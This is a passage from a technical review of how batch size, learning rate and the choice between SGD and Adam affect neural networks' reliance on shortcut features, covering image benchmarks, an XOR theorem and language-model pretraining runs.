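Batch size mattered about as much as the learning rate. The paper lists batch settings from 0.01 to 0.3333, presumably values of 1/B, so batches ranged from 100 examples down to 3. The lowest accuracies in the batch-size row almost match the lowest that the same network reached with batches of 100 in the learning-rate experiments. The improvement therefore very probably came from making the batches smaller.

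These results are consistent with an effect that depends on η/B. If the batch-size runs used a learning rate of 0.001, a batch of 3 has the same ratio as a batch of 100 at a rate of about 0.033, which is well inside the range of learning rates that helped. The momentum results also fit, because when the gradient is steady, momentum of 0.99 moves the weights about 100 times as far as no momentum.

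However, an L2 penalty and focal loss brought similar gains on Colored-MNIST without adding batch noise, so mini-batch noise is evidently one of several ways to reduce shortcut reliance. ASAM, which optimizes for flat minima directly, helped greatly on Colored-MNIST but raised the best accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR to only 34%, compared with 46% for small batches. This is some evidence against the idea that small batches help by finding flatter minima.

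Models with similar accuracy did not always have similar internal features. Barsbey and colleagues measured how selectively neurons near the output responded to a single class on test images where the shortcut did not predict the class. On MNIST-CIFAR, the highest average selectivity was 0.38 when they varied the learning rate and 0.26 when they varied the batch size, so small batches and large learning rates may not be fully interchangeable.

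### Confident errors on conflicting examples

Barsbey and colleagues propose that confident errors on conflicting examples disrupt the shortcut. This effect depends on how quickly the network's outputs grow. A large learning rate makes them grow quickly while the network still follows the shortcut, so its errors on the conflicting examples become very confident. Cross-entropy loss penalizes confident errors heavily, so these examples soon dominate the loss.

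Suppose a two-class network uses only the shortcut, so that its margin is m on every majority example and −m on every conflicting example, and conflicting examples make up 5% of the data. The table follows from the cross-entropy formula.

| | m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a majority example | 0.31 | 0.007 |
| Loss on a conflicting example | 1.31 | 5.01 |
| Conflicting examples' share of the total loss | 18% | 98% |

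When the shortcut's contribution m is 1, the majority examples push to strengthen it about seven times as hard as the conflicting examples push to weaken it. At m = 5, the conflicting examples push about eight times as hard as the majority. The two balance at m = 2.94. With small steps, m would approach this value gradually, whereas a large step can overshoot it and produce a strong correction. Barsbey and colleagues prove more generally that if all outputs are multiplied by k, the ratio of the conflicting examples' loss to the majority's grows roughly as k times an exponential in k.

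They also prove that the correction acts mainly on the shortcut part of a network that has separate parts for the two features. The gradient on that part comes to exceed that on the core part by an exponentially growing factor. But the proof assumes that the core part has already settled on a stable decision rule, so it can't explain how the core feature develops. Qiu and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite in their model, that the shortcut part was the stable one.

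The experiments give some support to the idea that large learning rates destabilise the shortcut. In a ResNet-18 trained on Colored-MNIST at a learning rate of 0.1, almost all neurons that responded more to digit class than to colour after about ten updates still did so at the end of training. Neurons that responded more to colour were less stable. In a fully connected network, a large update could abruptly reduce a neuron's use of colour.

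Across several data sets, test accuracy also correlated very strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that conflicting examples contributed during training. This measure would need adjusting to compare batch sizes, because a single conflicting example can account for most of the loss in a batch of 3.

The learning rate appears to have most of its effect early in training. On ordinary CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues started at a rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001 at different times. Keeping the high rate for only the first 1,000 updates, or two passes through the 50,000 training images with batches of 100, gave almost the full benefit. If the same applies to shortcuts, the explanation is unlikely to be the equilibrium that a population reaches after unlimited time, as in Li and colleagues' game.

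Puli and colleagues had suggested another reason for the benefit, namely that large learning rates keep the margins more even. In support of this, their best CelebA network had similar losses in the majority and conflicting groups. Barsbey and colleagues found the reverse on Colored-MNIST and Double MNIST, where the two groups' average losses were closer at low learning rates, so more even margins can't be the general explanation.

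### Adam against SGD

Changing the update rule can also affect shortcut reliance. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight with small but consistent gradients therefore moves about as fast as one with large gradients.

Suppose the shortcut in Nagarajan and colleagues' linear classifier has scale s = 10 and conflicts with the label in 5% of examples. The first step of GD moves the shortcut's weight nine times as far as the core feature's. The simplest version of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, moves both weights equally far. Because the shortcut's values are larger, it still contributes 10 times as much to the output as the core feature, compared with 90 times as much under GD.

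Vasudeva and colleagues compared the two optimisers on four benchmarks, using a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text. The larger batches had 512 examples for Waterbirds and MultiNLI and 1,024 for the other two. The smaller batches had 128 images or 32 texts.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, larger batches | 74.4% | 67.6% | 65.9% | 62.9% |
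| Adam, larger batches | 76.0% | 77.2% | 71.2% | 66.3% |
| SGD, smaller batches | 72.0% | 67.6% | 54.4% | 43.7% |
| Adam, smaller batches | 73.4% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |

Adam did better in all eight comparisons, although some differences are small relative to the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, its lead was under two points with either batch size. On CelebA with larger batches, the lead was almost ten points, but Adam's standard deviation was 8.2. The results on text are clearer, especially with smaller batches.

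In Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments, SGD's worst-group accuracy with smaller batches was unchanged on CelebA and fell on the other three data sets, by 19 points on CivilComments. This doesn't refute Mirzaie and colleagues, because Vasudeva and colleagues searched over learning rate, momentum and weight decay for the larger batches but fixed SGD's learning rate for the smaller ones. Average accuracy on CivilComments also fell, from 86.7% to 73.0%, which suggests that the fixed settings suited that task badly. But the comparison does show that other settings can outweigh any benefit of small batches.

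A network's initial weights and learning rate also matter. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on a two-class version of Domino with batches of 32. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on data with equal-sized groups raised it to 71.0% and 84.7%. The SGD network had therefore learned a good deal about the core feature but barely used it in its predictions.

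SGD's initial learning rate in that experiment was 0.001, the lowest that Barsbey and colleagues tried for a ResNet-18 on the similar MNIST-CIFAR dataset. SGD is known to do poorly at that rate, which may explain part of Adam's lead.

The clearest evidence that the update rule matters apart from batch noise comes from an experiment on artificial data with two informative inputs. GD and Adam both used all 5,000 examples at every step, so neither had batch noise, but GD learned a nearly straight boundary between the classes, while Adam learned a bent one that was closer to the best possible. Adam's boundary was less bent with batches of 50 than with the full batch, so in this case noise was associated with a simpler solution. However, neither input was a shortcut, and Adam's accuracy was only about a third of a percentage point higher than GD's.

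### What else changes with the batch size

Four other factors complicate these comparisons: the number of updates, the learning rate, how researchers choose the settings to report, and pretraining. The studies differ in how they handle the first three.

| Study | Length of training | Learning rate | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzaie and colleagues, images | Focus on networks near their best ordinary accuracy | Six rates per batch size | Highest worst-group accuracy |
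| Mirzaie and colleagues, text | Same focus | One fixed rate | Every batch size |
| Barsbey and colleagues | Until 100% training accuracy, in most runs | Varied separately from batch size | Lowest and highest accuracy |
| Vasudeva and colleagues, four benchmarks | Until convergence | Searched for larger batches, partly fixed for smaller ones | Best settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data |

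One pass through Waterbirds takes about 600 updates with batches of 8 and 19 with batches of 256. Mirzaie and colleagues focus on networks with good ordinary accuracy, so their large-batch networks are unlikely to have been badly undertrained. But they do not systematically weigh the gain in robustness against the extra training time, so a difference in the number of updates could still explain part of the gain.

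Barsbey and colleagues control training length better. They trained most networks until they reached 100% training accuracy, which gave slower ones time to catch up. When they continued some runs until the training loss was below 0.00001, test accuracy hardly changed at either low or high learning rates, so the poor results at low rates were not due to stopping too soon.

Longer training can also reduce robustness. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that worst-group accuracy can fall with more passes through the data when training gives the classes equal weight. Puli and colleagues' best CelebA network, taken from the 13th pass when its training loss was still about 0.4, had a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 41.1% for Sagawa and colleagues' network, which fitted almost every training image. Other settings also differed, but the comparison suggests that when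 training stops can matter more than the batch size.

If only the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, mattered, every batch size would reach the same best worst-group accuracy, provided the search included suitable learning rates. A batch of 256 needs a learning rate 32 times as high to match the ratio for a batch of 8. Mirzaie and colleagues found that small batches did better on images, so either their large-batch runs did not reach the matching rate, perhaps because training became unstable, or something besides the ratio matters. Smith and colleagues found that the ratio explained most of the variation in ordinary test accuracy, although smaller batches still did slightly better in some of their experiments.

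Smith and colleagues also tried taking several small steps on each batch before drawing the next, which did not significantly reduce ordinary test accuracy. The same procedure could separate the effect of noise from that of the gradient-variance penalty. On Waterbirds, taking 32 steps on each batch of 256 would give about as many updates per pass as taking single steps on batches of 8. With the same learning rate, the random movement per pass would also be about the same. But the variance penalty would be only about 1/32 as large, because it arises when a batch's whole update uses a gradient computed at the start, and repeated steps recompute the gradient as the parameters change. If the small-batch advantage disappeared under this procedure, that would be evidence for the penalty over noise as the explanation.

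Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy requires labels for the shortcut, which people training a network often lack. Without them, the benefit of small batches in Mirzaie and colleagues' CivilComments results would be easy to miss. Someone who chose the batch size by average accuracy would pick 32, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 54.9%, almost six points lower than batches of 8.

Someone who does have those labels can use them more directly, for instance by training on equal numbers of examples from each group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) compares such methods with more complicated ones. Studies of small batches need to compare them with data balancing as well as with large batches.

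A network pretrained to recognise many objects needs only to use its existing features for birds, whereas one that starts from random weights has to develop them. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), a simple convolutional network had a worst-group accuracy of 7% to 9% on Waterbirds, compared with 72% or more for the pretrained ResNet-50 that Vasudeva and colleagues trained with SGD. The architectures also differ, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap. The learning-rate effect does not depend on pretraining, since Barsbey and colleagues found it in networks that were not pretrained. Their ResNet-18 results are also the best evidence that small batches can help a network that has to learn both the core feature and the shortcut from the start.

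## Training on fresh data at every step

The image networks in these experiments were trained on each example many times. By contrast, in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training for large language models, nearly every batch consists of text the model has not yet been trained on. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, note that large pretraining runs have often made one pass or less over the available data. They add that a shortage of good text is making repetition more useful, and that parts of later training already repeat their data.

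Fresh data removes one of the main reasons a shortcut can persist. Bayat and colleagues found that, on a fixed data set, learning can stop once the network has memorised the examples that conflict with the shortcut. If every batch is new, memorising one such example doesn't help with the next. The network therefore keeps making errors on these examples, and the errors keep pushing it towards the core feature.

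With unlimited data there is no full batch, so the counterpart of full-batch training is gradient descent on the average loss over all possible examples. SGD approximates this more closely as its batches grow.

### An XOR with a linear shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this kind of training from start to finish in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share ρ of examples. The remaining numbers are random. The network has two layers of weights and ReLU neurons, and SGD trains both layers on a new batch at every step.

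At the start the network's output is close to zero, so all examples contribute about equally to the gradient. A neuron with weight w₃ on the shortcut input and output weight a is active on about half of the inputs. Among those, the shortcut agrees with the label more often than it disagrees, by a margin of 1 − 2ρ, so each step increases w₃ by about ηa(½ − ρ). Once w₃ dominates the neuron's input weights, the same step increases a by about ηw₃(½ − ρ). Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially. With η = 0.05 and ρ = 10%, the values in one of the simulations, both grow by 2% per step and double about every 35 steps.

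The XOR gets a much weaker initial push. Neither of its two inputs predicts the label alone, so a neuron learns about the XOR only from examples in which those two inputs determine whether it switches on. Because a new neuron spreads its weight over all d inputs, the share of such examples is on the order of 1/√d. Although the XOR weights can also grow exponentially, they start far behind.

The shortcut then slows them further. Majority examples soon have large margins and small gradients, so they contribute little to further training. The shortcut input also becomes large enough to determine by itself whether each neuron is active, which leaves even fewer examples where the XOR inputs matter. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that both effects strengthen exponentially with the square of the shortcut weight.

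The main theorem covers the strongest correlation, where ρ is much smaller than 1/log d and therefore shrinks to zero as the number of inputs grows. After on the order of log(d)/η steps, or slightly fewer in one version, the network classifies almost all majority examples correctly and almost all conflicting ones incorrectly. Earlier work had shown that about this much data is enough to learn the XOR when there is no shortcut.

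The theorem covers the network at that moment, but not what happens if training continues. Its proof needs batches much larger than d(log d)⁶ divided by the square of the initial weight scale. For the main simulations, with 100 inputs and a scale of 0.01, this threshold is about 10 billion examples. Batches this large make the noise negligible, so the result is in effect about GD and leaves open what small batches would do.

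The simulations don't fill this gap, because all of them use batches of 5,000.

| | Inputs | Neurons | Learning rate | Initial weight scale | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 100 | 10 or 50 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Larger network | 1,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 5,000 |
| Smaller initial weights | 100 or 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 or 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5,000 |

With ρ = 10%, the standard deviation of the share of conflicting examples is 0.4 percentage points in a batch of 5,000 and would be 10.6 points in a batch of 8. The code is public, and the networks are so small that repeating the runs with smaller batches would take little compute.

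### When the XOR catches up

If ρ stays constant as d grows, the shortcut weight eventually stops growing. Each update to this weight is proportional to 1 − ρ − ψ(m), where m is the shortcut's average margin and ψ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The update is zero at m = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), the same balance point as in the discussion of confident errors. If m rises above this value, the shortcut weight falls, which makes the XOR easier to learn.

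In the simulations with larger ρ, several neurons learned the XOR at around step 500, and the network could eventually classify both groups perfectly. Different neurons represented the two features, and the shortcut neurons remained. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary.

They support it with a simplified model of a single neuron. Once the shortcut has reached its balance point, the XOR weight grows at a rate of

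2ρ(1 − ρ) × ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

per unit of ηt, where t is the number of steps. At ρ = 10%, each conflicting example has nine times the gradient of a majority example but there are only a ninth as many, so the two groups contribute equally to this growth. The table applies their formula to an XOR weight that starts at 0.001, with η = 0.05. The shortcut's own growth would add a few hundred steps.

| Share of conflicting examples | Steps until the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight |
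|---|---|
| 25% | 340 |
| 10% | 370 |
| 5% | 530 |
| 1% | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 11,000 |

The model contains no noise. If it is right, plain GD on fresh data would also reach the core feature, and rare conflicts would only delay this.

Qiu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in larger experiments on fresh data. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time, their network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. The shortcut delayed this only slightly until its correlation with the label reached a certain strength, after which the delay rose steeply. On data sets of limited size, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance, as expected if the network can memorise the examples where the shortcut fails before it learns the core feature.

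They also found that the network kept a strongly correlated shortcut after it had learned the core feature. As in the four-point data set, relying partly on the shortcut still lowers the average loss, so examples that conflict with the shortcut keep smaller margins than the rest even when the network classifies them correctly.

These results may not carry over directly to language models, which are usually trained with Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam at similar training loss on the artificial data of Qiu and colleagues. They found that models trained with SGD relied heavily on the shortcut, while those trained with Adam made more use of the core feature. The difference between the optimisers also depends on batch size. Adam usually performs clearly better than SGD in language modelling, but Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found in *Is your batch size the problem?*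 that well-tuned SGD with momentum can perform about as well when batches are small.

### The same networks with and without repetition

In the best-known comparison of small and large batches on fresh data, *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained three networks at several batch sizes, once on data that was new at every step and once on a smaller, reused sample.

| Network | Fresh data | Reused data |
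|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of these images |
| ConvNeXt-T, an image network | ImageNet, a large set of photographs | 128,000 of these photographs |
| GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters | C4, a collection of web text | About 100 million tokens |

On reused data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but then got stuck, and small batches finished with a lower loss. On fresh data, large batches were ahead at every step count. (The ImageNet runs only approximate fresh data, since they made ten passes over randomly altered copies of the photographs.)

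These comparisons are between runs with the same number of updates, so the large-batch runs had used far more data. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of examples instead, large batches did worse. They conclude that the only advantage of small batches on fresh data is that they save computation.

Vyas and colleagues then asked whether noise leads to a different kind of solution or only delays reaching the same one. They trained GPT-2 small on batches of 64 for 2,880 steps and then switched to batches of 512. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the loss curve of a model trained on batches of 512 throughout, shifted in time. A similar switch on CIFAR-5m had the same effect. They call the shared route the "golden path" because, in their view, SGD follows the path of GD with some jitter.

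Two models with equal loss could still make different predictions, so the researchers also measured the total variation distance between models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. After the switch, a model that had started with small batches was about as far from a large-batch model as two large-batch models with different random seeds were from each other.

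This is good evidence that noise had no large, lasting effect on the models' predictions, but it is a weak test for shortcuts because the measure averages over ordinary test examples. If 1% of those examples conflict with a shortcut, two models that gave opposite answers on that 1% and agreed everywhere else would be only 0.01 apart. The ordinary difference between two seeds could easily hide a gap that small.

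### Why repetition could matter to the noise

The theory of the gradient-variance penalty implies the same division between fresh and reused data. In the two-batch derivation of Smith and colleagues, the first update changes the second batch's gradient, which adds η²H₂g₁ to the total movement. If the batches are independent draws from an unlimited supply, the average of H₂g₁ is the average second-derivative matrix times the average gradient. Two steps of GD on the average loss would add the same amount, so no penalty on variance remains.

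The penalty appears on a fixed data set because the batches in one pass are not independent, since examples in the first batch cannot appear in the second. Vyas and colleagues mention that Smith and colleagues found a bias in a single pass, where they themselves found none. The two results are mostly compatible because Smith and colleagues compare SGD with gradient flow on the examples in that pass, while Vyas and colleagues are interested in the loss on all possible data. The calculation leaves out terms of order η³ per step, which can add up over a long run, so it doesn't rule out every effect of noise.

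The evolutionary game depends even more fundamentally on repetition. The players in Theorem 12 are examples that return in every pass and can change strategy, so an example that appears only once has no later pass in which to switch.

### Newer pretraining runs

Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (October 2026) ran a larger comparison on language models in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* They trained three sizes of OLMo2 on C4, with about 20 tokens of fresh text per parameter. The small-batch and large-batch runs used the same amount of text, so the small-batch runs made 16 to 32 times as many updates. Batch sizes are given in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

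| Parameters | Batch sizes | Updates | Validation loss, small batches | Validation loss, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 32 and 512 | 30,518 and 1,908 | 3.461 | 3.514 |
| 600 million | 32 and 512 | 183,106 and 11,444 | 2.919 | 2.871 |
| 1 billion | 64 and 2,048 | 152,588 and 4,769 | 2.685 | 2.670 |

Small batches outperformed large ones only for the smallest model. For the other two, large batches reached a lower loss with a small fraction of the updates, even though Fazla and colleagues had tuned the learning rate only for small batches. A schedule that began with small batches and enlarged them during training did best at every model size. These results agree with Vyas and colleagues' conclusion that noise brings no hidden benefit to the loss on fresh text.

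Their image experiments suggest that repetition matters mainly when the network can fit the data almost completely. After 200 passes over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small batches had the highest training loss but the lowest test loss. After 90 passes over ImageNet, large batches had the lower test loss, 0.914 against 0.926. Training loss was close to zero on the CIFAR sets but stayed around 0.8 on ImageNet, so the network had not memorised the ImageNet training images. Waterbirds and Colored-MNIST are closer to the CIFAR case, because networks routinely fit them perfectly.

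None of these pretraining experiments measured reliance on a shortcut, which would barely affect average loss. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to a two-way choice 99% of the time, and a core feature always does. A model that uses only the shortcut can reach a loss of 0.056 on that choice. If one token in a thousand involves such a choice, using the core feature instead lowers average loss by about 0.00006. That is much less than the standard deviation between seeds in Fazla and colleagues' runs, which was between 0.003 and 0.010.

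Noise can also change properties of a model other than its loss. Cattaneo and Shigida derive that Adam is biased towards flatter or sharper regions depending on its averaging settings, and that this dependence reverses between small and large batches. They report that their experiments, including one with single-pass pretraining, support the prediction. They also cite evidence that sharpness after pretraining affects how much a model forgets in later training. Whether sharpness affects shortcuts is unknown. Their derivation, like that of Smith and colleagues, averages over the orders of a fixed set of examples.

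Small batches could also encourage shortcuts. *Watch Out Your Album!* (2025), which studies the fine-tuning of models that handle both images and text, proposes that small batches teach models chance correlations with private content unrelated to the task. If a coin flip decides whether each image gets a mark, the mark matches a two-class label exactly, or exactly in reverse, in one in eight batches of 4 but only one in 128 batches of 8. In the paper's experiments, adding private content to the images changed the gradients more when batches were smaller. On one data set, the cosine similarity between gradients with and without the content was 0.78 for single examples and 0.85 for batches of 8. But opposite coincidences are equally likely and should largely cancel over many batches, so a larger change in each gradient doesn't show that the model learns a lasting shortcut.

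### Learned first and used at the end

The results on fresh data contradict the claim that noise helps only if that claim is meant to apply to all training. Li and colleagues and Mirzaie and colleagues found benefits from noise on fixed data sets, in networks that could memorise the exceptions. Both groups also measured errors on conflicting examples. Li and colleagues object that earlier studies of batch size assumed test data from the same distribution as the training data, and this objection also applies to the pretraining studies.

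The XOR theorem is also compatible with the claim that batch noise favours core features, because that claim concerns which feature a network uses when training ends. The theorem shows that the network learns the shortcut first. It also shows that, when conflicts between the shortcut and the XOR are extremely rare, the shortcut still determines the predictions at the point where the network would otherwise have learned the XOR.

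On fresh data, whether the network comes to favour the core feature seems to depend mostly on whether training lasts long enough. Small batches may therefore help simply by allowing more updates from the same number of examples, regardless of noise. In the simplified XOR model with ρ = 1%, learning the core feature takes about 2,000 steps in all. With a million examples, each used once, batches of 5,000 allow 200 updates, so training ends while the network still relies on the shortcut. Batches of 250 allow 4,000 updates at the same learning rate, which is enough.

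For language models, it is therefore more plausible that mini-batch noise favours core features in fine-tuning on small, repeated data sets, such as those Mirzaie and colleagues used with BERT, than in pretraining. The two settings overlap, because web text contains duplicates and some pretraining runs now repeat their data.

CIFAR-5m would allow a direct test of whether the benefit of small batches depends on reusing data. An experimenter could add a coloured border that matches the class in 95% of images, then train at several batch sizes, once on 5 million fresh images and once on 50,000 repeated ones. Every run would use the same number of updates and the same learning rate. If small batches lowered the error rate on test images with mismatched borders only in the repeated runs, their benefit would depend on reuse. If they lowered it in both, mini-batch noise would have an effect that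 measurements of average loss have not shown so far.
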